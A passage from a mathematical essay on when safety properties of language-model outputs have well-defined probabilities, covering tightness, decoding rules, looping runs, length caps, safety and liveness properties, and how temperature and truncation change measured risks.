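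The second step matters most because it finds one compact set for all lengths, which gives a single $\varepsilon > 0$ that bounds the probability of stopping at every step from below. The probability of still running after $n$ steps is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to 0. A separate compact set for each length would be easy to find, but the minimum probability of stopping could then fall towards 0 as the text grew, as it does in the second small model.

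Recurrent networks don't get this guarantee automatically, because they apply another round of computation with every token. Du and colleagues show that a recurrent network is tight if its activation function is bounded. A network with an unbounded activation function is also tight if the size of its state, multiplied by a constant that depends on the output vectors, eventually grows no faster than $\log t$. The third small model grows at exactly this rate.

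The theorem assumes an idealised transformer with exact arithmetic, fixed weights and a softmax output. The model must also be defined for texts of any length, whereas real models have a limited context window. Du and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover sparse alternatives to softmax, which can give a token probability 0. Rounding can also do this. In half precision, a 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^-8, so probabilities much smaller than this would be stored as 0.

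Even where the assumptions hold, the lower bound on the end token's probability may be extremely small. If that probability is always at least $\varepsilon$, the mean number of steps is at most $1/\varepsilon$, which is a million tokens for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. If the probability stayed at $10^{-6}$, about 97% of runs would still be going after 32,000 tokens. The proof doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, and it could be far smaller. Suppose a model has GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and we know only that its scores lie between −15 and 15. In the worst case, the end token has the lowest score and all other tokens have the highest, which gives the end token a probability of about 2 × 10^-18. If the probability stayed at that value, generation at a hundred tokens per second would take about 170 million years on average.

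### Decoding rules that remove the end token

The proof also assumes that the software draws tokens from the model's own distribution, but in practice it often doesn't. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Each of these rules can drop EOS from the candidates, and if this happens at every step, the output never ends.

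The tight version of the bigram model ends with probability one, but greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.85 both reduce that probability to zero. As Du and colleagues note, greedy decoding writes a forever because a has probability 0.7 after every a. Nucleus sampling always excludes EOS because more likely tokens already exceed the threshold. After a, the tokens a and b together have probability 0.9, and after b, the token b alone has probability 0.9.

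Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that any decoding rule that excludes at least the least likely token at each step can cause a tight model to generate text that never ends. They constructed a recurrent network that is tight because its hidden state is bounded, but that always gives EOS the lowest score, so excluding just one token per step makes every output endless. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such networks, but the paper also reports that networks trained on Wikipedia articles generated outputs far longer than any training text.

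Their simplest remedy is to keep EOS among the candidates at every step. Removing other tokens and rescaling can only raise its probability, so the floor $\varepsilon$ still applies. This doesn't help greedy decoding, so for that case they redesigned the output layer to make the EOS probability rise steadily towards 1.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, objected that a steadily rising end-token probability describes language poorly. A text may well stop after "I am a boy", but if it goes on with "and you are a girl", the probability should first drop sharply. They let the probability rise and fall freely as long as it is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ at step $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a constant the designer chooses. Once this lower bound passes 1/2, the end token is the most probable token, so even greedy decoding stops. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$,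 the bound passes 1/2 after about 7,000 tokens.

### Dead ends

Developers who need output in a fixed format, such as a number or valid program code, often block all tokens that would break the format. This can create a dead end, a prefix after which no permitted token is left. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, for example, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) prompted GPT-2 for a real number between 0 and 1, allowed only the format "0." followed by digits, and kept the 200 most probable tokens at each step. If the first decimal was a digit from 1 to 5, the output always ended there. After any other digit, none of the 200 candidates was permitted. The probability of a dead end was about 0.434.

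When tokens are blocked, a run can finish, go on forever or get stuck. No run in this example goes on forever, but the finished outputs have a total probability of only 0.566. A total below one therefore doesn't by itself prove that some outputs are endless.

Iturbide and colleagues remove dead ends by also blocking the tokens that lead to them. This can create new dead ends one step earlier, so their procedure backtracks and repeats the step until none remain. The set of possible outputs stays the same, but their probabilities change, so a probability measured after the repair belongs to a different distribution. In the GPT-2 example, the five remaining outputs each become about 1.8 times as likely.

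### Measurements of runs that don't end

Researchers can't observe an endless output, but they can observe a run that reaches the token limit. In the last two years they have reported many such runs for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The figures below come from *GVS5H* (2026), which tested programming; *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks; *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026); and *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), a paper on choosing a model for each question.

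| Model | Token limit | Runs that reached it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 128,000 | 0 of 500 | *GVS5H* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 128,000 | 150 of 500 | *GVS5H* |
| Mirothinker 1.5 30B | about 32,000 | 13% | *Medmarks* |
| MiniMax M2.5 at temperature 0 | 32,768 or 65,536 | 27 of 1,500 | *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* |
| Three models together | 65,536 | 31 of 45,000 | *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* |

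The tasks differ, so the rows don't rank the models. Reaching the limit also doesn't always mean that a run would never end. In *GVS5H*, many of the cut-off runs already contained a complete solution, and a higher limit raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.8% to 70.0%, so at least some of them only needed more room. In 25 of the 31 cut-off responses in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, the last 4,096 tokens repeated exactly, and in four of these the model repeated a single token. These runs look much more like endless ones, though a finite piece of text can't prove that the repetition would never have stopped.

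Average output length is a poor guide to the risk that generation won't end. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) compared reasoning models under a limit of 8,192 tokens. On its preference datasets, GPT-oss used far fewer tokens per question on average than Qwen3-Thinking but hit the limit more often, apparently because it tended to get stuck in loops.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed study in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%,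 while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Most models looped more often on harder problems, and higher temperatures reduced looping.

One of their explanations is that a model may learn to move on without learning which step is correct. Suppose that the training texts go back to an earlier point with probability 0.3 and take the correct next step with probability 0.7. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is then the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. Random sampling would take one of the five steps with probability 0.7 at each visit and soon leave the loop. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task of this kind and found that they looped under greedy decoding.

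They also found that models assign a repetition higher probability the longer it lasts. In this respect a loop resembles the second small model, in which each further token makes the end less likely. A transformer's floor on the probability of ending keeps that probability from shrinking to zero, but only if the software samples from the full distribution.

Sampling at a higher temperature usually helps generation end, but not always. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* reports that when MiniMax M2.5's 27 failed calls were repeated at temperature 1.0, 25 finished and two looped in all three further attempts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar trouble with small Qwen models, which on many prompts never got from reasoning to answering. The report sets a reasoning limit of 32,000 tokens, a number it calls arbitrary.

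### What a length cap changes

A cap of $n$ tokens makes every model tight. Iturbide and colleagues describe the cap as a change to the next-token distributions that gives EOS probability 1 after $n$ tokens and leaves the earlier distributions as they are. This satisfies the first case of the exact criterion, $s_t=1$ for some $t$. There are then finitely many possible outputs, and their probabilities add up to one unless a run can reach a dead end.

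However, the capped model gives some outputs a different probability. Without a cap, an output $x$ of length $n$ has probability $\bar p(x)\,\bar p(\text{EOS}\mid x)$. With the cap, it has probability $\bar p(x)$, because all longer outputs that begin with $x$ are now cut down to $x$. The text alone doesn't show whether the model had finished or was cut off, so telling these cases apart requires recording why each run stopped.

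How much this matters depends on the event. If the event is that the output contains a forbidden token, a cap can only lower its probability, since it cuts off some outputs before the token appears. If the event is that the output contains no refusal, a cap can raise the probability by cutting off a refusal that was still to come. In either case, the capped and uncapped runs produce the same output unless the uncapped run goes beyond $n$ tokens. For every event $E$, therefore,

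$$|P_{\text{capped}}(E)-P(E)|\le P(\text{the uncapped output has more than } n \text{ tokens}).$$

The model from the previous section draws a, b and EOS with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Its output contains b with probability 0.2 without a cap and about 0.1998 with a cap of ten tokens. The difference is about 0.0002, well below the bound's right-hand side of $0.6^{11}$, or about 0.004.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. Even the 31 cut-off responses in 45,000 are a share of about 0.0007, roughly 700 times a probability of one in a million. A measurement with a cap can establish how often the capped system produces an event that rare, but the bound barely limits how often the same model would produce it if its responses could run longer.

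## Which safety properties have a well-defined probability

With a length cap, there are finitely many possible outputs, so every property has a probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that have it. Without a cap, a property has a probability if we can build it from cylinder sets using countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Most properties that matter for safety need only two or three such steps.

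### From a single token to long-run behaviour

Let $V_n$ be the event that token $n$ of the output is a violation. A rule may forbid a particular token, or a judge may read the first $n$ tokens and decide whether the last one completes something forbidden. In both cases, $V_n$ depends only on the first $n$ tokens, so it is a cylinder set. We can build the other properties from these events. Let $N_n$ be the number of violations among the first $n$ tokens.

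| Property | Construction |
|---|---|
| Token $n$ is a violation | $V_n$ |
| There is a violation by token $n$ | $V_1\cup\dots\cup V_n$ |
| There is a violation somewhere | $\bigcup_n V_n$ |
| There is never a violation | complement of $\bigcup_n V_n$ |
| There are infinitely many violations | $\bigcap_m\bigcup_{n\ge m}V_n$ |
| The long-run share of violations exceeds $\theta$ | $\bigcup_k\bigcap_m\bigcup_{n\ge m}\{N_n/n>\theta+1/k\}$ |

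The fifth construction means that for every position $m$, a violation occurs at $m$ or later. Du and colleagues use events of this form when they apply the Borel–Cantelli lemmas to generation that may not end. In the last row, the set where $N_n/n$ exceeds a fixed number is a cylinder set, because the first $n$ tokens determine $N_n$. The term $1/k$ rules out a share that stays above $\theta$ but converges to it.

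The long-run share of bad tokens may not converge. If stretches of good and bad tokens alternate and each is twice as long as the one before, the share swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The construction in the table uses the upper end of such swings, and a similar one uses the lower end. Both define events, but anyone who reports a long-run frequency has to choose between them.

The small model that draws a, b and EOS with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 shows how these events differ when b is the violation. The third token is b with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036, and b appears somewhere with probability 0.2. It appears infinitely often with probability 0, because the model is tight. If we remove the end token and rescale, the model draws a with probability 5/6 and b with probability 1/6 forever, so b appears infinitely often with probability 1. By the law of large numbers, the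 long-run share of b is 1/6 with probability 1. The event "more than 10% of tokens are b" therefore has probability 1, and "more than 20% are b" has probability 0.

### Safety and liveness

Someone reading an endless output as it appears can confirm that it contains a violation once they see one, but can never confirm that it contains none. No finite amount of reading can show whether it contains infinitely many violations. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized this difference in definitions that computer scientists still use. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property $P$ is a set of such sequences.

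A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a sequence $\sigma$ is not in $P$, there is a position $i$ such that

$$\sigma_1\dots\sigma_i\,\beta\notin P\quad\text{for every infinite sequence }\beta.$$

The bad thing has therefore happened by position $i$, and nothing that follows can undo it. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time.

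A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, $P$ is a liveness property if for every finite sequence $\alpha$ there is an infinite sequence $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta\in P$. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the equivalent condition that every finite sequence is the beginning of some member of $P$, so no finite sequence rules out the good thing happening later. Termination is a standard example.

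Tightness is weaker than termination in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because for them a program has a property only if every possible run has it. The small model could write "a" forever, so it doesn't satisfy termination in this sense, even though an endless run has probability zero.

Every safety property $P$ has a well-defined probability. A finite string is a bad prefix if no continuation of it is in $P$. By the definition of safety, a sequence violates $P$ exactly when it begins with a bad prefix. There are only countably many finite strings, so the set of violations is a countable union of cylinder sets and is therefore measurable. This holds even if nobody can describe or recognise the bad prefixes.

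It also gives a formula. Let $B$ be the set of shortest bad prefixes, those that contain no shorter bad prefix at their start. No sequence can begin with two different members of $B$, so their cylinder sets are disjoint and

$$P(\text{violation})=\sum_{x\in B}\bar p(x).$$

For the rule "no b", $B$ consists of the strings that end in b and contain no other b. The earlier calculations for the two small models added up the probabilities of these same strings.

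Liveness properties don't always have a well-defined probability. For example, we can start with the coin-toss set $S$, which has no well-defined probability, and add all sequences that consist only of H from some point on. The result is a liveness property, because any finite string can continue with H forever. We added only countably many sequences, and their total probability is zero, so the enlarged set still has no well-defined probability.

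Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense ones, but there is also a short direct proof. Given a property $P$, let $\bar P$ contain every sequence whose finite beginnings can all be extended to members of $P$. This is a safety property. Let $L$ contain the members of $P$ and every sequence outside $\bar P$. The sequences in both $\bar P$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite string can be extended to a member of $L$. If the string can be extended to a member of $P$, that member is also in $L$. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside $\bar P$ and so are in $L$.

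For example, "the output ends and contains no b" combines the safety property "no b" with the liveness property "the output ends". The safety part always has a probability, so a property can lack one only because of its liveness part.

The complement of a safety property is usually not a safety property. *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) uses the term co-safety for sets in which a finite prefix suffices to show that a sequence belongs. "The output contains b" is a co-safety property. Estimates of harm nearly always concern co-safety events, because they give the probability that a safety property fails.

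### Properties written in temporal logic

Engineers often state such properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for how conditions change along a sequence. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always not b" is a safety property, "eventually b" is a co-safety property, and "always eventually b" means that b appears infinitely often. Cimatti and colleagues recall an earlier result that a formula defines a safety property exactly when we can rewrite it as "always $\alpha$", where $\alpha$ refers only to the present and the past. We can therefore check such a safety property by examining only the text so far after each token.

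Katoen notes in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that every formula of linear temporal logic defines a measurable set. The same is true of ω-regular properties, the larger class of properties that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading an infinite sequence. Researchers commonly trace the result to Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985).

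This again follows from a construction from cylinder sets. We can choose a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the next token, and which accepts or rejects an output based only on which states it visits infinitely often. "The machine is in state $q$ after $n$ tokens" is a cylinder set. "The machine visits $q$ infinitely often" then has the same form as the fifth row of the table, and the property is a finite combination of such events. Some measurable properties are not ω-regular. For example, the table shows that "more than 20% of tokens are b in the long run" is an event, but it isn't ω-regular because a machine with finitely many states can't keep an exact count.

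Measurability depends on the set of outputs, not on the model that generates the text, so these results apply to a transformer as well as to a small Markov chain. The methods for calculating the probabilities are harder to apply to a transformer. For a finite Markov chain, one combines the chain with the machine and solves a system of linear equations. For a transformer, each prefix would need its own state, and there are infinitely many prefixes unless the output length is capped.

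*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies a probabilistic temporal logic to language models. It makes the problem finite by fixing a maximum length and following only the most likely tokens at each step. Its queries have the form "the probability that $\varphi$ eventually (or always) holds is at least $p$".

### Any property of an output that ends

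If a model is tight, every set of outputs has a probability, whether or not a logic can express the set. The finite outputs in any set $E$ form an event. The infinite outputs in $E$ may not, but they lie inside an event of probability zero.

The set of endless outputs in $E$ may still fall outside the smallest σ-algebra, but we can give it the value zero without contradiction. Adding all subsets of events of probability zero in this way is known as completing the measure. The outer-measure construction in Carathéodory's theorem does so automatically if we keep all the sets it accepts. For every $E$, we then have

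$$P(E)=\sum_{x\in E,\ x\text{ finite}}p(x).$$

Measurability can therefore be an obstacle only when endless outputs have positive probability, and even then it isn't always one. In the first bigram example, which leaks 2/3 of its probability, almost all endless outputs consist of some a's followed by b forever. There are only countably many of these, so we can add up their probabilities as we do for finite outputs.

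In an example from Carrasco and colleagues, a model begins with a with probability 0.3 or b with probability 0.7. After b, the end token is the least likely of three tokens, so keeping only the top two removes it. Every output that begins with b then continues forever as a sequence of a's and b's, and there are uncountably many such sequences. Sets of these outputs can lack a probability. For any set of outputs, however, adding up the probabilities of its finite members leaves at most 0.7 undetermined.

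### Violations beyond a given length

In practice, measurements cover only some number $n$ of tokens. Let $T$ be the position of the first violation, with $T=\infty$ if there is none, and let $\tau$ be the position of the end token as before. A first violation after token $n$ is possible only if the model is still generating at that point, so

$$P(T<\infty)-P(T\le n)=P(n<T<\infty)\le P(\tau>n).$$

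This is a one-sided version of the bound for a length cap. We can tighten it by counting only runs that are still going and have had no violation so far, which have probability $P(\tau>n,\ T>n)$.

A simple model shows how per-token risk accumulates. At each step it writes a violation with probability $h$, stops with probability $s$ and otherwise writes a harmless token. For the first violation to come at step $t$, the first $t-1$ steps must all produce harmless tokens, so

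$$P(T<\infty)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h-s)^{t-1}h=\frac{h}{h+s}.$$

If the risk per token is $h=10^{-6}$ and an output takes about a thousand steps on average ($s=10^{-3}$), the probability per output is about 0.001. If outputs were ten times as long on average ($s=10^{-4}$), it would be about 0.01.

The truncation bound is valid here but loose. The probability that the model is still generating after 10,000 tokens is $(1-s)^{10{,}000}$, or about 4.5 × 10^-5, while the probability of a first violation after that point is about 4.5 × 10^-8. The bound counts every unfinished output as a future violation, but only about one in a thousand will become one. Determining the total to within 1% of its value takes about 11,500 tokens using the bound, although about 4,600 are enough.

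The calculation extends to models whose per-token risk varies. If the probability of a violation at the next step is never more than $h$, whatever the text so far, the expected number of violations is at most $h$ times the mean number of steps. The probability of at least one can't exceed the expected number, so

$$P(T<\infty)\le h\,E[\tau].$$

Tightness alone doesn't make either bound useful. The earlier recurrent network, which stops at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, has an infinite mean length. If each token it writes is a violation with probability $10^{-6}$, the bound based on mean length is infinite, but the exact probability of a violation is only about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ because most outputs are very short. The truncation bound is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to $10^{-7}$ only after about ten million tokens.

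### When generation never stops

The formula $h/(h+s)$ tends to one as $s$ goes to zero, however small $h$ is. More generally, a model that never stops and gives every token a probability of at least some fixed $\delta>0$ after every prefix will eventually write any given finite string with probability one.

The proof divides the output into blocks. Let the string have $m$ tokens, and cut the output into consecutive blocks of $m$ tokens. Whatever came before, the next block matches the string with probability at least $\delta^m$. The probability that none of the first $k$ blocks matches is therefore at most

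$$(1-\delta^m)^k,$$

which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Starting the same argument later in the text shows that the string appears infinitely often. Since there are only countably many finite strings, the model even writes all of them with probability one.

A transformer is guaranteed to stop because the softmax function keeps the end token's probability above a fixed floor. Softmax provides a similar floor for every other token, so if an operator blocks the end token and samples from all the others, the same argument guarantees that every forbidden string eventually appears. The wait may be extremely long, however. For a five-token string and a floor of $10^{-6}$, the proof shows only that the mean wait is at most 5 × 10^30 tokens, or about 10^21 years at a hundred tokens per second.

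A probability of one therefore does not show how safe an endless process is. The table compares two models that never stop, one that writes a violation at each step with probability $10^{-6}$ and one that does so with probability $10^{-9}$.

| Tokens generated | Probability of a violation, $h=10^{-6}$ | Probability of a violation, $h=10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 0.001 |
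| 1 billion | nearly 1 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row fails to distinguish them. A useful measurement of such a process therefore needs a stated number of tokens (a horizon) or a rate, such as the expected number of violations per million tokens.

The floor has to be uniform. Suppose that an endless model writes b at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$. This is always positive, but the probability of never writing b is

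$$\Big(1-\frac14\Big)\Big(1-\frac19\Big)\Big(1-\frac1{16}\Big)\cdots=\frac12.$$

Decoding rules that drop unlikely tokens can also remove the floor, since a token that never makes the list can't appear.

For models that do stop, the floor means that under full softmax sampling, the output begins with any given string of $m$ ordinary tokens with probability at least $\delta^m$. If the string counts as a violation wherever it appears, the probability of a violation is therefore never exactly zero. Developers can't guarantee that the model will never write the string, so they have to choose a probability they are willing to accept.

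### A definite value that no algorithm can find

An event can have an exact probability that nobody can compute. Du and colleagues don't address computability, and they note that treating it properly would need further machinery. For tight models, at least, we can in principle approximate the probability to within any $\varepsilon > 0$, provided that we can compute the next-token probabilities and the judge always reaches a verdict. We list all finite outputs in order of length, add up the probabilities of those with the property, and separately add up the rest. Tightness guarantees that the sum of the two totals approaches one. Once that sum exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, the first total is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability.

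If the model isn't tight, the procedure can fail. For example, a model might simulate a computer program step by step, writing the token "a" after each step while the program runs, and "b" and then EOS if it halts. Every next-token distribution is easy to compute, and "b appears somewhere" is a countable union of cylinder sets. Its probability is one if the program halts and zero if it doesn't. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts, so no algorithm can compute this probability for every such model. If "b" appears during a simulation, the probability is one, but until then the lower bound stays at zero and the upper bound at one.

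For real systems, the amount of computation required is a more immediate problem than undecidability. Capping the output length guarantees that the calculation ends, but still leaves far too many sequences to list.

### Properties that the tokens do not determine

A measurable event must also match the safety property it is meant to represent. The outcomes are token sequences, so any property defined on them must be the same for identical sequences. Many things that people mean by "harmful" don't meet this condition, because truth, intent and actual harm depend on facts outside the text. "The museum is open today" may be true on Tuesday and false on Monday. The same chemical instructions may go to a teacher or to someone planning an attack, and a reader may or may not act on them.

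One remedy is to enlarge the outcome space so that each outcome includes the output and the relevant facts about the world. If $q(\text{harm}\mid x)$ is the probability that output $x$ leads to harm, then

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_x p(x)\,q(\text{harm}\mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon with probability 10^-4, and one in a hundred recipients would use them to hurt someone. The probability of harm is then 10^-6. The language model determines the first number, but the one-in-a-hundred figure has to come from evidence about people, so measuring the model more precisely doesn't make that figure less uncertain.

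Researchers usually replace the property with a judge's verdict. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a measurable function that labels every sequence of at most $L$ tokens as harmless or harmful. Every function on these sequences is measurable because there are only finitely many of them, but a function must always give the same text the same label. The paper allows the judge to be a list of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier or human moderators, but two moderators may disagree about the same text, and one moderator may change their mind. We can handle this by replacing the verdict with $j(x)$, the probability that the judge labels $x$ as harmful. The quantity to measure is then $\sum_x p(x)\,j(x)$.

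Temporal logic still needs a judge, because it describes when a condition holds but not what the condition is. Gross and colleagues therefore require the user to supply a function that turns each text into a whole number, for example by counting male and female terms, and they apply the logic to these numbers. The resulting probability is only as meaningful as the count, and a text can be unfair to women even if it uses male and female terms equally often.

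### Once harmful, always harmful?

Nazeri and colleagues also require that the set of harmful outputs be prefix-closed, meaning that if a sequence is harmful, so is every longer sequence of at most $L$ tokens that begins with it. They call such a set a safety set, although it contains the harmful responses. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the safety property is the complement of this set. Prefix closure makes calculation much easier because a search that reaches a harmful prefix can count the prefix's entire probability without exploring any continuation.

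Suppose an output begins "Drinking bleach cures infections" and continues "is a dangerous myth". A judge should label the first four words as harmful if it reads only those, but not the whole sentence. So even though the judge is right both times, the set of texts it labels as not harmful isn't prefix-closed.

This leaves two different events: "some prefix of the output is harmful", which is prefix-closed by construction, and "the finished output is harmful", which is not. Suppose a model writes the four words with probability 0.02 and then refutes them nine times out of ten. If nothing else it writes is harmful, the first event has probability 0.02 and the second 0.002. A search that stops at the fourth word and counts all continuations as harmful would report at least 0.02, which is at least ten times too high as a lower bound on the probability that the finished output is harmful.

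The same problem arises with the word "eventually" in a temporal-logic query. If a text counts as biased when it has unequal numbers of male and female terms, then "the text is eventually biased" is true of "he or she", because the counts are unequal after the first word.

The better choice of event depends on the harm. If an assistant runs a command that deletes a database, an apology in the next sentence doesn't undo the deletion. If it gives complete instructions for a poison and then warns against using them, the reader still has the instructions. These harms fit Alpern and Schneider's idea of a bad thing that is irremediable. Later text can, however, correct false claims and bad advice, at least for a reader who reads to the end. If the reader sees the text as it appears and may stop at any point, the case for counting prefixes is stronger.

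Prefix closure also depends on the judge. A list of forbidden tokens satisfies it automatically, because a token that has appeared stays in the text. A classifier or a human moderator may not. Nazeri and colleagues say that they make no assumptions about the judge's internal structure and need only its verdicts. But their method does assume that those verdicts are prefix-closed, and checking a sample of them can disprove this but can't prove it. One can enforce it by defining a new judge,

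$$H^*(x_1\dots x_k)=\max_{i\le k}H(x_1\dots x_i),$$

which labels a text as harmful if the original judge $H$ would have labelled any part from the beginning as harmful. This takes up to $k$ verdicts for a text of $k$ tokens, and it deliberately counts the refuted claim about bleach as harmful.

If only the finished answer matters, the judge can label an output harmful only after it reaches the end token or the length limit. "The finished output is not harmful" is still a safety property, because the whole output, including its end, marks the violation and can no longer change. A search can still measure the property's probability, but it has to follow each branch to the end before counting it as harmful.

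## Fixing the distribution that the probability refers to

Even a clearly defined event has no probability until we specify which next-token distributions to multiply. A network's weights determine a score for every token after every prefix. The probability also depends on the software that turns scores into tokens, the text that precedes the user's question and, for an agent, the outside world. Two people can therefore correctly measure the same event on the same weights and get results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

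### Decoding settings

Let $z_v$ be the score of token $v$ after the current prefix and $p(v)$ its softmax probability. In this section $T$ stands for the temperature, a positive number that divides every score before the softmax:

$$q(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour tokens that are already likely, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

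Top-k and nucleus sampling, as we saw, each keep only a set $A$ of likely tokens and rescale their probabilities:

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}\ \text{ if } v\in A,\qquad q(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

Below, $\rho$ stands for the threshold of nucleus sampling.

Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens and draws each from the same distribution: c with probability 0.6, d with 0.3, e with 0.09 and x with 0.01. The event is the output "x x".

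| Setting | Probability of x at one step | Probability of "x x" |
|---|---|---|
| $T=2$ | 0.058 | 1 in 300 |
| $T=1$ | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $T=0.5$ | 0.00022 | 1 in 21 million |
| $T=1$, top-k with $k=3$ | 0 | 0 |
| $T=1$, nucleus with $\rho=0.95$ | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 makes the event about 70,000 times rarer, and either truncation rule makes it impossible. The effect grows with the number of unlikely tokens an event requires. Truncation can also raise a probability. With $k=3$, the probability of e rises from 0.09 to 0.091 because e receives part of the probability that x loses.

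The order of the operations can matter too. Aboulalaâ describes the usual order, temperature then top-k then nucleus sampling, as a convention. Swapping temperature and top-k makes no difference, since temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, but swapping temperature and nucleus sampling does. In the example, a nucleus threshold of 0.95 removes x if we apply it before a temperature of 2. If we apply the temperature first, c, d and e together have a probability of only 0.942, so x stays and keeps its probability of 0.058.

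Applying a temperature to each token generally gives a different distribution from applying it to whole outputs. Suppose a model begins with a (probability 0.6) or b (0.4). After a it has two equally likely continuations, and after b only one. The three outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the one that begins with b is the most likely. A temperature of 0.5 on whole outputs squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the b output to 0.47. The same temperature on each token lowers it to 0.31, because b is the less likely first token. An output's old probability is therefore not enough to compute its probability at a new per-token temperature, which requires the full next-token distribution at every step.

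In the language of probability theory, a decoding rule is a change of measure. If $P$ is the measure under plain sampling and $Q$ the measure under the decoding rule, the probability of an output $x$ changes by the factor

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=\prod_t\frac{q(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

With temperature alone, this factor is always positive, so one can in principle reweight samples from either measure to estimate a probability under the other. With truncation, one can still reweight plain samples to estimate a probability under the truncated model, giving weight zero to outputs that model can't produce. The reverse doesn't work, because samples drawn under truncation contain no information about the outputs it excludes.

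Default settings can remove ordinary outputs. Iturbide and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, for a number between −1 and 1, using the recommended temperature of 0.7, $k=20$ and $\rho=0.8$. They allowed only number formats and searched outputs of up to four tokens. Negative numbers had probability 0 because of the settings; a full softmax would have left them some probability. When they asked for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, a newer version of the same model wrote 1.23e-1 in all 3,000 generations.

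Aboulalaâ points out that plain sampling is the only rule that reproduces the fitted model exactly, and recommends it for studying the model itself. Aboulalaâ also explains why operators rarely use it. If implausible tokens have a total probability of 3% at each step, an output of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. A safety measurement usually concerns the system that people use, so the operator's settings are usually the right ones. Results obtained with those settings provide little evidence about how the same weights behave when someone else runs them at a higher temperature.

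### Cut-off outputs and prompts

A length cap is another decoding setting, and a measurement needs a rule for outputs that reach it. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 20 outputs finish and are harmful, 950 finish and are harmless, and the cap cuts off 30. If the deployed system has the same cap, users receive those 30 texts as they are, so the judge should assess them as they are. If the question is about a system without the cap, the 30 are undecided, unless they already contain something harmful that no continuation could undo. The share of harmful outputs in this sample is then between 2% and 5%. Leaving out the 30 gives 20/970, or 2.1%, but this estimates the probability of harm given that the output ends within the cap, which is a different quantity and is misleading if harmful answers tend to be long.

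Besides the user's question, the prompt $c$ includes any earlier messages and descriptions of available tools. Most chat systems also put a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before the question and wrap both in special tokens that mark who is speaking. A change to any of these can change every next-token distribution that follows.

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with three ways to ask for the same fact. One can let the model complete "Paris is the capital of", ask it a question, or ask the question after a few solved examples. In each case, the probability of the answer France is a sum over all strings that express it, but the three sums condition on different texts and needn't be equal. The paper also distinguishes these sums from a probability that the model writes down when asked for one. If we ask a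 model how often it would help with a dangerous request and it replies "never", that reply is one more sampled output, not a measurement of the sum.

### One text, several token sequences

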